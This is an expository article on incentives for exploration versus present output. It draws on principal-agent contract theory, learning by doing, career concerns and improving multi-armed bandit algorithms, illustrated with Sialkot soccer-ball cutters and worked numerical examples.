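# Paying for present output or for exploration: incentives for people and AI systems that improve with experience

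## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Incentives for exploration are payments, or reward signals in artificial intelligence, meant to lead a learner to try methods whose worth is still uncertain. They matter when the learner improves with experience, because the method that yields most today may not be the one that would yield most after a few trials. Economists study them in contract theory, where an employer sets the pay of a worker whose actions the employer cannot fully observe. Computer scientists study a closely related problem in reinforcement learning, where a designer trains a system by scoring what it does.

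Leather cutters in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan whose workshops make about 30 million soccer balls a year, have faced a simple form of the choice between present output and exploration. A cutter lays a hand-held metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, brings a hydraulic press down on it, slides the sheet along and repeats. The standard ball needs 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but even an experienced cutter using the usual die wastes 20 to 24 percent of a sheet when cutting pentagons. In 2012 a team of economists gave some of the city's firms a new die that packs the pentagons more tightly. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports that the new die raises the yield of a sheet from about 250 pentagons to about 272 and cuts total cost by roughly 1 percent, in an industry with profit margins near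 8 percent.

The new die also slows the cutter down, at least while he learns to place it. Of 85 firms in the baseline survey, 79 paid cutters a fixed sum per ball, typically around 1.5 rupees, and nothing extra for saving leather. Atkin and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that pentagons take twice as long to cut with the new die. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so each ball would take a third longer and the cutter's hourly earnings would fall by a quarter. The owner saves about 2 rupees on a basic ball that costs 211 rupees to make, and that saving is more than the cutter's whole fee for the ball. In the long run the new die seems to be only slightly slower than the old one, but the cutters could not have known this before they tried it.

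### Principal, agent and hidden action

The owner in this story is the *principal*, the party that sets the pay, and the cutter is the *agent*, the party that does the work. *Moral hazard* is the problem that arises when the principal sees results but not the agent's actions. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), published when Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the economics prize for their work on contracts, the problem arises because the parties' interests conflict and nobody can observe every action perfectly. The standard example is insurance, where a driver with full cover may grow careless. An insurer who could observe every careless act could pay for all true accidents in full and refuse claims for reckless ones. Likewise, an employer could pay a fixed salary to a worker who always acted in both parties' interest.

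Sialkot fits this description a little loosely. An owner can see which die a cutter is using but cannot easily judge how well it works for a practised cutter, so Atkin and colleagues model the cutter as better informed than the owner. In most of the theory, the principal cannot see the action itself and can base pay only on output.

A *piece rate* is a fixed payment for each success or unit of output, like the cutter's 1.5 rupees. Piece rates have worked well in routine work. Ederer and Manso, in *Incentives for Innovation*, cite the windshield installers of the Safelite Glass Corporation, whose productivity rose when management replaced fixed wages with piece rates. They also cite farm workers in the Philippines who, for the same calorie intake, lost more weight on piece rates than on fixed pay, presumably because they worked harder. But Ederer and Manso point out that such studies concern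 jobs where output depends mainly on effort. Workers in these jobs have little to discover about how best to do the work.

*Limited liability*, the rule that the agent's pay can never be negative, also restricts what a principal can offer. Without it, a worker could buy the job outright for a lump sum, keep everything he produced and choose his methods as an owner would, though few workers could afford to. Under limited liability, the worst a principal can do to an agent who fails is pay him nothing.

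### Exploration and exploitation

The other pair of terms comes from March (1991). *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* contrasts "the exploration of new possibilities" with "the exploitation of old certainties". March uses both terms broadly. Exploration includes search, experimentation, play and risk taking, while exploitation includes refinement, production and efficiency. Narrower definitions are enough for calculation. *Exploration* is trying a method whose value is uncertain, and *exploitation* is using the method already known to work. Exploitation here does not mean treating workers unfairly.

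March saw danger in either extreme. An organisation that only explores puts its resources into experiments but gets few of the benefits, because it never becomes good at anything it discovers. One that only exploits can settle permanently on a mediocre way of working. He thought the second danger was more insidious, because the returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that explored. The same is true for the Sialkot cutter, who would lose earnings now for a later result he cannot foresee, while the saved leather would belong to the owner.

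The cutter can also improve through practice, which makes him faster with whichever die he uses. Economists call this *learning by doing*, meaning growth in productivity that comes from producing, with no time set aside for it. It is easy to confuse with exploration, in which he tries the new die to find out whether it is any good and may learn that it isn't.

### The same questions in reinforcement learning

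Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, without giving it worked answers. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic setup as an agent interacting with an environment. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action. "Agent" here means any system that acts, not only one hired to act for someone else. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and a *reward* is a number that scores an action in the situation where the agent took it.

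Suppose a company trains a language model to repair faulty computer programs. One attempt at one program, from reading the code to submitting a fix, is an *episode*, meaning one attempt at a task from start to finish. The designers might set the reward at 1 when the repaired program passes its tests and at 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards that training maximises. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 (commonly written γ) that multiplies a reward once for every step or attempt it lies in the future:

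return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the discount factor as determining the present value of future rewards, and an economist would read it the same way. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 today. If a task can go on for ever, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that designers often discount even when every episode ends.

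*Deployment* is the use of the trained system on real tasks for users. A failed experiment during deployment leaves someone worse off, whereas in training it mostly wastes computing time.

The designer who sets an AI system's reward corresponds roughly to the principal, and the system to the agent. The parallel is loose because the reward is a quantity in a training procedure, not income paid to the system. But it is close enough that one numerical example can cover both people and AI systems.

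### The two-method example

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) brought exploration into contract theory by placing a bandit problem inside a relationship between a principal and an agent. A bandit problem is the standard mathematical model of trial and error, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines can learn which pays best only by spending money on them. The example here keeps Manso's structure but changes his numbers.

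Work lasts two periods. In each period the agent either succeeds, which is worth 10 to the principal, or fails, which is worth nothing. The agent can use a known method, try a new one or shirk. The known method succeeds half the time. The new method is either good, with a success rate of 0.9, or bad, with a success rate of 0.1, and the chance that it is good is 7/16. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoffs.

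| | Chance of success at the start | After one success with it | After one failure with it | Effort cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Known method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New method | 0.45 | 0.8 | about 0.16 | 1.5 |

The bottom row follows from counting. If 160 new methods, 70 good and 90 bad, are each tried once, the good ones produce 63 successes and the bad ones 9, so 72 of the 160 trials succeed, a rate of 0.45. Of those 72 successes, 63 came from good methods, so after one success a new method is good with probability 0.875, and its chance of succeeding again is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. Of the 88 failures, only 7 came from good methods, so by the same calculation the chance of success after one failure is about 0.16.

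These figures meet Manso's definition of an exploratory method, one that looks worse than the known method before anyone has tried it and better after one success (0.45 < 0.5 < 0.8). He also assumes that trying one method reveals nothing about the other.

Now suppose that a single person bears the effort and keeps the output, as a self-employed cutter would, so that there is no incentive problem. Using the known method twice gives 1.0 expected successes. The exploring plan is to try the new method first, stay with it after a success and go back to the known method after a failure. It gives

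0.45 + (0.45 × 0.8) + (0.55 × 0.5) = 1.085.

The whole advantage comes from being able to switch. Someone who used the new method in both periods regardless of the result would expect only 0.9 successes. Someone who first tried it in the second period would expect only 0.95, because no time would remain to use what the trial revealed.

The cost of effort narrows the gap between the two plans. Surplus is the value of output less the cost of effort. Wages do not affect it because they only transfer surplus from one party to the other. The known method costs 1 in each period, so exploitation leaves a surplus of 10 − 2 = 8. The exploring plan costs 1.5 in the first period, then 1.5 again with probability 0.45 or 1 with probability 0.55, for an average total of 2.725. Its surplus is 10.85 − 2.725 = 8.125. Exploring gives up 1 in the first period, when the new method's surplus is 3 and the known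 method's is 4, in return for a 0.45 chance of gaining 2.5 later, which is worth 1.125. Shirking throughout would leave a surplus of 5.

Manso gives the general condition for exploration to be worthwhile when effort costs nothing. Write p₁ for the known method's chance of success, E[p₂] for the new method's average chance at the start, and E[p₂|S] for its chance after one success. Exploration yields at least as much as exploitation if and only if

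E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂|S] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂|S] − p₁).

The fraction on the right is the most first-period success that a decision-maker should be willing to give up for the information. In the example it is 0.15/1.3, or about 0.115, so the new method is worth trying if its average chance of success is at least 0.385. Its average chance is 0.45, well above that threshold. In the example Manso uses to illustrate his contracts, the new method is not worth trying. Its chance of success starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.7 after a success, while the known method's is 0.5, so exploring gives 0.86 expected successes and exploiting gives 1. These numbers are useful for showing what a contract for exploration looks like, but a principal who faced them would not want to offer one.

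The test is stricter when effort is counted. Exploring adds 0.085 expected successes but also 0.725 of expected effort, so it is better than the known method only if each success is worth at least about 8.5. At a value of 10, its advantage is just 0.125. This assumes Manso's discount factor of 1. If the second period counted for less than eight-ninths as much as the first, the known method would be better.

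A longer future has the opposite effect, as Manso also observes. If there is a third period, and the worker can stay with the new method for both remaining periods after an early success, the first-period sacrifice is still 1 but the expected gain doubles to 2.25. The advantage of exploring therefore grows from 0.125 to 1.25. In the two-period version, a colleague who can copy the discovery has exactly the same effect, because both workers benefit from a sacrifice that only one of them makes.

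The self-employed cutter should therefore explore, though only by a narrow margin. A principal who hires someone else to do the cutting wants the same plan carried out, but before any wages are paid, the principal gets the extra output from exploring, worth 0.85, while the agent bears the extra 0.725 of effort. Manso notes two special cases. If neither method requires effort from the agent, the two have no conflict and face a plain bandit problem. If the new method requires so much effort that no agent would ever use it, only the ordinary problem of keeping a worker from shirking remains.

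Between those cases, the principal must rely on results that reveal very little about what the worker did. A first-period failure has probability 0.5 under the known method, 0.55 under the new one and 0.75 under shirking. One failure therefore gives the principal some reason to suspect shirking, but almost no way to tell which method the worker used.

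## Learning by doing when effort is hidden

A Sialkot cutter who works harder this month cuts more panels now and, through learning by doing, cuts faster next month. His piece rate pays him for the extra panels in both months, so he does not have to choose between earning and improving. Growth in skill therefore does not by itself make pay for present output short-sighted, even when the owner cannot see how hard he works. If anything, it gives him a stronger incentive to work hard at a given piece rate.

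### Why skill strengthens a given incentive

Prat (2014), in *Dynamic Contracts and Learning by Doing*, worked this out for an agent whose effort has two effects. It raises output at once, and it adds to a stock of skill that raises output later. The journal version, *Dynamic contracts and learning by doing* (2015), has the same conclusions. Time in the model is continuous. With a for effort and h for skill,

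output per period = a + h + noise

change in skill per period = a − δh

where δ is the rate at which skill decays without practice. At δ = 0.1, a unit of skill shrinks to 0.90 after one period and to 0.61 after five. The principal sees output but neither effort nor skill, and the noise stops him from working out either one. A long-term contract binds both sides until a fixed date T and can make pay depend on the whole record of output.

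The sensitivity of pay to output, b, is what the agent gains when output is one unit higher than expected. Prat measures that gain in expected lifetime utility, because a good month can raise future pay as well as this month's. For a risk-neutral worker on a plain piece rate, b is the piece rate.

Now suppose that the agent puts in one extra unit of effort at time t. Output rises by one unit straight away, which is worth b(t) to him. His skill is also one unit higher. By a later time s, a fraction e^(−δ(s−t)) of that unit remains, so output at time s is higher by that fraction, and each unit of it is worth b(s). He discounts the future at a rate ρ, the continuous-time counterpart of a discount factor (a rate of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of about 0.905 per period). He keeps adding effort until one more unit costs him as much as all these gains together:

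marginal cost of effort at t = b(t) + E[ ∫ₜᵀ e^(−(ρ+δ)(s−t)) b(s) ds ]

The E is an expectation, because later sensitivities may depend on future output. If skill vanishes as soon as it forms, the integral is zero and the current sensitivity alone has to cover the cost of effort. Sannikov (2007) had found the same result for agents who do not accumulate skill, in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*.

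With a constant sensitivity, the right-hand side becomes b × [1 + (1 − e^(−(ρ+δ)(T−t)))/(ρ+δ)]. The table applies this formula with discounting and decay rates of 0.1 each. Its last column gives the constant sensitivity at which an agent would supply a unit of effort that costs him 0.6.

| Time left in the contract | Agent's gain from one unit of effort | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | b | 0.60 |
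| 1 period | 1.9b | 0.31 |
| 5 periods | 4.2b | 0.14 |
| 10 periods | 5.3b | 0.11 |
| Endless | 6b | 0.10 |

The principal's gain from effort is calculated the same way. Over an endless future, a unit of effort produces 1 unit of output now and another 5 later, after discounting. An agent paid a constant share of output gets that share of all 6 units, so sharing output this way does not bias him towards the present, but an end date does. With one period left after the current one, he counts only 1.9 of the 6 units, although his skill will outlast the contract.

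A principal who wants steady effort to the end must therefore raise the sensitivity as the end approaches. An agent who foresees the rise will keep up his effort at a slightly lower sensitivity until then, because the skill he builds now will earn more later. One period before the end, a sensitivity of 0.25 is enough, whereas a constant sensitivity would have to be 0.31.

### Cheaper incentives and better insurance

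Output depends partly on luck, so a principal who ties pay to output has to compensate a risk-averse agent for the uncertainty. If the prospect of becoming more skilled also motivates the agent, the principal can tie pay less closely to output and give him a steadier income.

Prat confirms this by solving for the best contract with no end date when the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that his dislike of a given gamble does not change as he grows richer. The contract always calls for full effort, and the expected wage bill is higher when skill decays faster. With the values Prat uses in his simulations, his formula implies that wages are about a quarter as volatile when skill decays at 0.1 per period as when effort leaves no skill behind. Skill also makes the principal less inclined to give up on incentives and pay the agent a fixed income for doing nothing.

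Hidden effort is harder to analyse when it builds skill, because an agent who shirks then knows more about his own skill than the principal does. The principal infers the agent's skill from the effort the contract called for. If the agent secretly does one unit less, he has one unit less skill than the principal believes, and after five periods he is still 0.61 units short. From the day he shirks, the two forecast his output differently. It is therefore not enough to check that the agent gains nothing from a single lapse, since having lapsed once might make it worthwhile to lapse again. Prat derives a further condition that ensures no sequence of lapses benefits the agent, and shows that his contract satisfies it as long as skill does not grow on its own.

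The agent does not benefit from his secret. His output will keep falling short of the principal's forecast, and because his pay rises with output, he will earn less than if he had met it.

The agent values skill because he trusts a promise that extra output will still earn him b next year. If he instead expected the owner to take away the whole gain by cutting the rate whenever workers become faster, he would lose 5b of his 6b incentive in the endless contract with both rates at 0.1.

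### When employers find out how able a worker is

Economists also use "learning" to mean discovering a quality that the worker already has. The best-known example is Bengt Holmström's theory of *career concerns*. His *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studies a worker whose ability neither the worker nor the employers know at the start. Wages can reflect the worker's past record but not his current output. Competition among employers pushes each wage up to the output they expect from him, so he works hard to raise that expectation.

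Employers allow for the effort they expect a worker to make, so on average they judge his ability correctly. He still has to make that effort, because if he did less, they would mistake the lower output for lower ability.

Suppose that employers' estimate of a worker's ability is as reliable as if they had watched him for ten periods. An extra unit of output today raises the estimate, and so his wage, by 1/10 at once, 1/11 after one period and 1/20 after ten. For a risk-neutral worker with an endless career and a discount rate of 0.1, these gains add up to about 0.60. This incentive weakens as the estimate becomes more reliable. Forty periods later, when the estimate rests on the equivalent of fifty periods of output, an extra unit is worth only 0.17 to him.

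Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's model and found that the results stay qualitatively the same. Prat and Jovanovic (2014), in *Dynamic contracts when the agent’s quality is unknown*, extended the pattern to workers who dislike risk. Once the employers' estimate is reliable enough, these workers make no effort.

Holmström found that career motives can do harm as well as good, because a worker cares about returns to his reputation and a firm cares about its financial returns, and these can differ. *Career Concerns and the Nature of Skills* (Cisternas, 2018) found that effort can be inefficiently high early in a career when it produces output directly and skill changes for reasons outside the worker's control. But when output comes only from skill, and skill comes only from past effort, the worker always invests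 too little. Reputation thus gives a worker less reason to improve than Prat's long-term contract, under which he knows he will share in the output his skill produces.

### When both sides find out how hard the job is

Uncertainty about a worker's ability has the opposite effect when the incentive comes from a contract instead of the labour market. Prat and Jovanovic studied an agent of unknown but fixed ability who signs a long-term contract with one principal. If the agent shirks, output falls. The principal, who assumes he worked as agreed, underestimates his ability and expects less of him from then on. The agent knows this estimate is too low, so he can meet the lowered expectations with less effort, or exceed them and collect the reward. Economists call this *belief manipulation*.

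It enters the incentive condition with a minus sign:

marginal cost of effort at t = b(t) − E[ ∫ₜᵀ e^(−ρ(s−t)) w(s) b(s) ds ]

Here w(s) is the amount by which an extra unit of output at time t raises the estimate of the agent's ability at time s. These are the same fractions, 1/10, 1/11 and so on, as in the career-concerns example, where they added up to a gain of 0.60 for the worker. Under an endless contract with constant sensitivity, they become a deduction of 0.60b, so an extra unit of effort brings the agent only 0.40b. After forty periods, the deduction falls to 0.17b and the incentive rises to 0.83b. With the same discount rate, growth in skill gave an incentive of 6b.

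If effort builds skill, an agent who shirks knows he is worse at the job than the principal believes, and his pay will suffer for it. If the agent and principal are instead still learning how able he is, he knows after shirking that he is better than the principal believes, and he profits from it. The principal has to offset that profit by tying pay more closely to output, which makes a risk-averse agent's pay depend more on luck.

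Prat and Jovanovic explain the contrast with Holmström by what each arrangement rewards. Markets pay for talent, so a worker wants to look able. A principal who has committed to a contract uses pay only to draw out effort, so the agent prefers to look less able than he is. In their simulations, effort follows nearly opposite paths over a career under the two arrangements. In the market, the worker makes full effort while his ability is uncertain and none once it is clear. Under the long-term contract, the principal asks for no effort early on, when incentives would cost too much, and full effort later.

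Prat and Jovanovic rely on a particular form of noise and a binding long-term contract. Bhaskar (2012), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*, found the same temptation under much more general assumptions about what output reveals. In his model, the uncertainty is about whether the job is easy or hard, and the principal can commit to pay for only one period at a time.

In a small example with invented numbers, a job is equally likely to be easy or hard. An agent who works succeeds 80 percent of the time if the job is easy and 50 percent if it is hard. An agent who shirks succeeds 50 percent of the time if it is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. After a failure, the chance that the job is easy falls to 29 percent if the agent worked, but only to 38 percent if he shirked, because shirking explains part of the failure. The principal assumes that he worked and offers a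 new contract just attractive enough for someone who puts the chance at 29 percent. The shirker expects to do better than that, so the contract is worth more to him than his alternatives. He has the same advantage after a success, because he then puts the chance at 71 percent and the principal puts it at 62 percent.

When there are more than two possible results, some might leave a shirker more pessimistic about the job than the principal is. He could then turn down the new contract without loss. Bhaskar proves that at least one result always leaves the shirker more optimistic than the principal, as long as results that are evidence of effort are also evidence that the job is easy. Shirking therefore raises what the agent can expect from later contracts, so the principal has to reward success more strongly today to prevent it.

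A longer relationship makes this worse when the principal can promise nothing beyond the current period. Stronger incentives next period make a secret advantage at the start of that period more valuable to the agent, so this period's incentives must be stronger still, and so on back to the first period. Bhaskar and Mailath (2019) conclude in *The curse of long horizons* that in a very long relationship the principal never does best by inducing effort all the time. Bhaskar suggests that firms might shorten the relationship, for example by moving managers between plants even when this loses local knowledge. Binding long-term contracts help because an agent who becomes pessimistic can no longer quit, but Bhaskar finds cases in which their only advantage is to smooth the agent's income.

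Prat and Jovanovic find that pay depends less on output as information accumulates, but this doesn't always hold. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an agent who chooses only how hard to work on a problem of unknown difficulty gets a share that rises over time.

### When learning takes time from production

Most jobs combine several of these forces. *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages* (Camargo, Lange and Pastorino, 2022) combines skill growth, career concerns and performance pay in one model and fits it to the personnel records of 5,364 male managers at an American service firm between 1981 and 1988. Bonuses made up only about 4 percent of the managers' pay. That share rose early in their careers, then fell to about a third of its peak.

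That decline is hard to explain with the theories above. Prat's model and the standard career-concerns account both predict that an older worker's pay will follow his performance more closely once neither a growing skill nor a growing reputation motivates him. Camargo and colleagues reach a different result because in their model the best level of effort changes over a career. Early effort is worth more because the worker has decades to use the skill it builds, so firms reward it more. In Prat's model, the principal wants maximum effort at every date, so skill only reduces what he must offer to get it.

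Camargo and colleagues estimate that performance pay accounts for more than 30 percent of wage growth over a career, by encouraging effort that builds skill. The firm's records do not measure effort or skill, so the estimate depends on the model being correct about both.

Evidence from a farm supports the same conclusion. *Incentivizing Learning-By-Doing* (Zivin, Kahn and Neidell, 2019) compares fruit pickers on a plain piece rate with pickers who could also earn a one-time bonus for reaching an output threshold. Under the bonus, pickers at every level of productivity improved considerably. Under the plain piece rate, improvements were small and confined to the least productive. Many pickers' output ended up just above the bonus threshold, but the gains from learning were significantly larger than the firm's resulting losses. A stronger reward for present output evidently made these workers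 learn more. The small improvements under the plain piece rate suggest, though, that practice alone may not teach much.

People get better at picking fruit by picking it, but other skills need time away from production, such as time spent studying a manual or taking a course. Camargo and colleagues call this "learning-or-doing", and their model allows for it by letting productive effort reduce the growth of skill. For the managers they study, however, they estimate that productive effort adds to skill. When learning reduces output, constant pay for output no longer reliably rewards learning.

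The following illustration keeps Prat's discounting and decay, again at 0.1 each, but supposes that producing teaches nothing. The agent can spend an hour producing, which yields 1 unit of output, or learning, which adds 0.5 to his skill. With τ periods left in the contract, the extra skill will yield

0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2τ))/0.2 = 2.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2τ))

units of output before the contract ends, after discounting. This exceeds the 1 unit he gives up only if τ is more than about 2.55. An agent who gets a constant share of output therefore stops learning about 2.55 periods before the end. Because the illustration has no diminishing returns, he would spend every hour learning until then and every hour producing afterwards. A real worker would presumably taper off.

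Whether he learns depends on how long he will keep receiving his share, not on its size, because doubling the share doubles both what he loses by learning and what he gains. Under a *short-term contract*, which covers a single period with no binding promise about later pay, the hour of learning returns only 0.45 units, so he never learns. If he could count on the same share forever, the hour would return 2.5 units.

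A principal who wants more learning can make the agent's share rise over time. With two periods left, an hour of learning returns 0.82 units, so it is worthwhile for the agent if his share is about to rise by at least 21 percent. The principal can also keep paying the agent for results after he has left. Prat mentions a later model by Sannikov in which the best contract can postpone some payments until after the relationship has ended. That model fits managers whose decisions affect a firm long afterwards.

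## How skill in one method discourages trying another

A cutter who has used the same die for ten years gives up more output while learning another method than an apprentice does, because learning by doing has made him good at the old one. This is true even if he owns the workshop and keeps everything he produces, so his reluctance to switch can arise without a principal or a badly designed wage.

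A small gain in skill at a known method can make a new method no longer worth trying, even if the new method hasn't changed. In the two-method example, the known method succeeds half the time and trying the new one is barely worthwhile. If practice had raised the known method's success rate to 51 percent, using it twice would leave a surplus of 8.2, compared with 8.18 for exploring.

The new method can also improve with practice. Suppose a cutter's current method always yields 10 per period, while a new one yields 6 at first and gains 1 with each use until it reaches 14. A second cutter is less skilled and gets only 7 from the current method.

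| Periods since the switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of the new method | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Running gain if the old method yields 10 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −10 | −10 | −9 | −7 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Running gain if the old method yields 7 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 34 |

The skilled cutter breaks even after nine periods and the less skilled one after three. At his worst point, the skilled cutter is 10 units behind, a full period's output, while the less skilled one is never more than 1 unit behind.

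The comparison makes the second cutter's switch look somewhat better than it is, because he might have improved at the old method too. If his yield with the old method would have risen from 7 to 10 over the next three periods, switching would not put him ahead until the eighth period.

Discounting widens the difference between the two cutters' incentives to switch. With an infinite horizon, the skilled cutter gains from switching only if his discount factor is above about 0.84, whereas roughly 0.5 is enough for the cutter stuck at 7. If both have a discount factor of 0.8, the skilled cutter stays at 10 forever, while the other switches, matches him in the fifth period and eventually produces 40 percent more.

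### Expertise that belongs to one technology

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models expertise as knowledge of how to run a particular technology. Each technology has a maximum output, so an agent's output can grow in the long run only if he keeps switching to better ones. He loses part of his expertise with each switch, and he loses more when the new technology is a bigger leap. An agent can therefore become so good at one technology that he never switches again, while a less skilled agent keeps switching and eventually produces more than he does, a reversal economists call *overtaking*.

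The working paper behind the article, *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1994), sets out the mechanism in full. Every technology has a best setting that the agent does not know, and his output falls with the square of his distance from it. The best setting also fluctuates at random from one period to the next. Write x for the variance of the agent's belief about the setting, so that a smaller x means more expertise, and v for the variance of the fluctuations. Each technology is g times as productive as the one before it, for the same expertise. If the agent can move up only one step at a time, his expected output this period, relative to the scale of his current technology, is

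staying: 1 − x − v

switching: g(1 − αx − c − v)

Here α measures how much of his old uncertainty carries over to the new technology, and c is the fresh uncertainty the new technology adds. Using a technology for one period reduces x to vx/(v + x).

Suppose g = 1.5, α = 0.5, c = 0.25 and v = 0.3. A master who knows his technology perfectly has x = 0. He can produce 0.7 by staying or 0.675 by switching, so if he looks only at the current period he stays, and he will face the same choice in every later period. A novice with x = 0.2 can produce 0.5 by staying or 0.525 by switching, so he switches. After using each technology for one period, he can produce about 0.83 on the next one and 1.25 on the one after that. He passes the master in the second period, though he never knows any technology as well as the master knows his.

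The master's disadvantage comes from c. He has no old uncertainty to lose, so switching methods raises his variance from 0 to 0.25. The novice was already uncertain, and his variance rises only from 0.2 to 0.35.

In this model, skill discourages switching when αg is less than 1. When αg is greater than 1, an extra unit of expertise is worth more on the next technology than on the current one, so the skilled agent switches first. Jovanovic and Nyarko suggest computer chips as a likely case, because each generation builds on the last. They also give an example in which the agent uses every technology for exactly two periods, the first to get acquainted with it and the second to become skilled enough to switch. For other parameter values, either everyone switches all the time or no one ever does.

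Evidence from scientific careers fits the assumption that performance drops more after a larger change. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that 7.4 percent of papers closest to their authors' usual field were among the 5 percent most cited, compared with 2.2 percent of those furthest from it. These figures describe the papers written after a move, so they give little evidence of whether the scientists did better in the end.

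### How patience changes the result

The master in the illustration compared only this period's outputs. If he switches, he loses 0.025 now, but next period he can move to a better technology again and produce 0.86 instead of 0.7. If there is always a better technology to move to, a discount factor of about 0.11 is enough to make him switch. The cutter who could reach 14 needed a discount factor of 0.84, because he had only one better method to move to and learned it slowly.

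Karp and Lee (2000) showed in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* that overtaking can still occur when agents care a little about the future, but never when they are patient enough. A forward-looking agent upgrades at every level of expertise at which a short-sighted agent would, and at some others too. When the forward-looking agent is indifferent between upgrading and keeping his current technology, upgrading always reduces his current output.

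Jovanovic and Nyarko prove that a short-sighted agent's expected output rises every period, because he switches technologies only when the new one is immediately better. Only an agent who looks ahead would choose to produce less for a while, so a temporary fall in output can be a good sign.

However, if the technologies differ so much that always switching would result in negative output, even a very patient agent has to stop switching and practise from time to time.

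### When nobody knows how far a method will improve

The cutter in the first example knew that the new method would reach 14. Suppose instead that it might level off at 9. Either way it yields 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the first four periods, so he cannot tell whether it will keep improving until the fifth, when it yields either 10 or another 9. By then he has produced 10 or 11 fewer units than he would have with the old method.

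Computer scientists study this problem as the *improving multi-armed bandit*. A learner chooses among k options over T periods, and each option's reward depends only on how many times the learner has used it. Rewards never fall with use, and they are concave, meaning that each gain is no larger than the one before. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, describes the underlying decision as whether to stick to something or give up.

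Without concavity, early results would not show whether an option was worth continuing. An option could yield nothing for the first half of the available time and 1 per period after that, and until then it would look exactly like an option that never yields anything. Concavity means that a method that has stopped improving will never start again, so the cutter who sees a second 9 can safely go back to his old die.

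The usual measure of a learner's performance is *regret*, the difference between the total reward of the best option and the total the learner earned. In an ordinary bandit problem with fixed success rates, good algorithms make the average regret per period shrink towards zero. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, use a case with only two options to show why no algorithm can guarantee this when rewards improve with use.

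Suppose a learner chooses between two options in each of 100 periods. The better option yields 0.01 on its first use, 0.02 on its second, and so on up to 1 on its hundredth, for a total of 50.5. The worse option yields the same amounts up to 0.5 on its fiftieth use and then stays at 0.5, for a total of 37.75. The learner can't tell them apart until it has used one of them more than 50 times. If that one is the worse option, fewer than 50 periods remain, and the better option would start at 0.01 and not reach 0.5 in that time. The learner then does best to keep using the worse option, although its total will be at least 12.75 lower than if it had used the better one from the start.

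If a coin toss decides which option is which, this happens half the time. Dividing the periods equally between the two options is even worse, yielding only 25.5. With 1,000 periods and correspondingly gentler slopes, settling on the worse option loses about 125, so regret grows in proportion to the number of periods.

### What an algorithm can guarantee

Since some regret is unavoidable, researchers ask what fraction of the best option's total an algorithm can guarantee. An approximation factor of 5 means it earns at least a fifth. For deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, the best guaranteed factor is proportional to k, the number of options, because an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out which option it will use least and make that the good one.

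Random choices take away some of this advantage, but Blum and Ravichandran prove that in the worst case the best option's total is at least √k/3 times a randomised algorithm's expected total, where k is the number of options. In their example, which runs for T periods, one option's reward keeps rising with use, while the others stop rising after T/√k uses. With 100 options and 1,000 periods, each of the others stops rising after 100 uses, at a tenth of the good option's final reward. The learner has time to take at most nine options past that point, so it has at most a 9 percent chance of finding the good one. Its expected total is at most about 132, compared with 500 from using the good option throughout.

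The algorithm picks an option at random, keeps it as long as its reward stays above a rising threshold, and then tries another. If the algorithm is given the best option's final reward, its total reward is within a factor proportional to √k of the best possible, where k is the number of options. If it has to estimate that reward, the factor is proportional to √k log k.

These bounds describe the worst case, in which good options rise in a straight line. Many real learning curves rise early, and Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, show how much that helps. They describe the shape of the curves by a number β between 0 and 1, chosen so that every option satisfies

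f(t) ≥ f(T) × (t/T)^β

where f(t) is its reward on the t-th use. A quarter of the way through, an option is sure to have reached a quarter of its final reward if β is 1, and half of it if β is 0.5. The best possible factor is proportional to k^(β/(1+β)). With 1,000 options, that expression is about 32 when β is 1 and 10 when β is 0.5. The algorithm gains by raising its threshold and giving up on slow starters sooner.

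Blum and colleagues also combine this approach with a search for proof that one option is best. Concavity means that an option's reward can rise by at most its latest gain multiplied by the periods remaining. If one option's present reward exceeds the highest reward that any other could still reach, the algorithm commits to it. If the algorithm finds no proof in time, it returns to the threshold method. On learning curves for 22 machine-learning methods, the best threshold varied across 27 datasets, but for most datasets the differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

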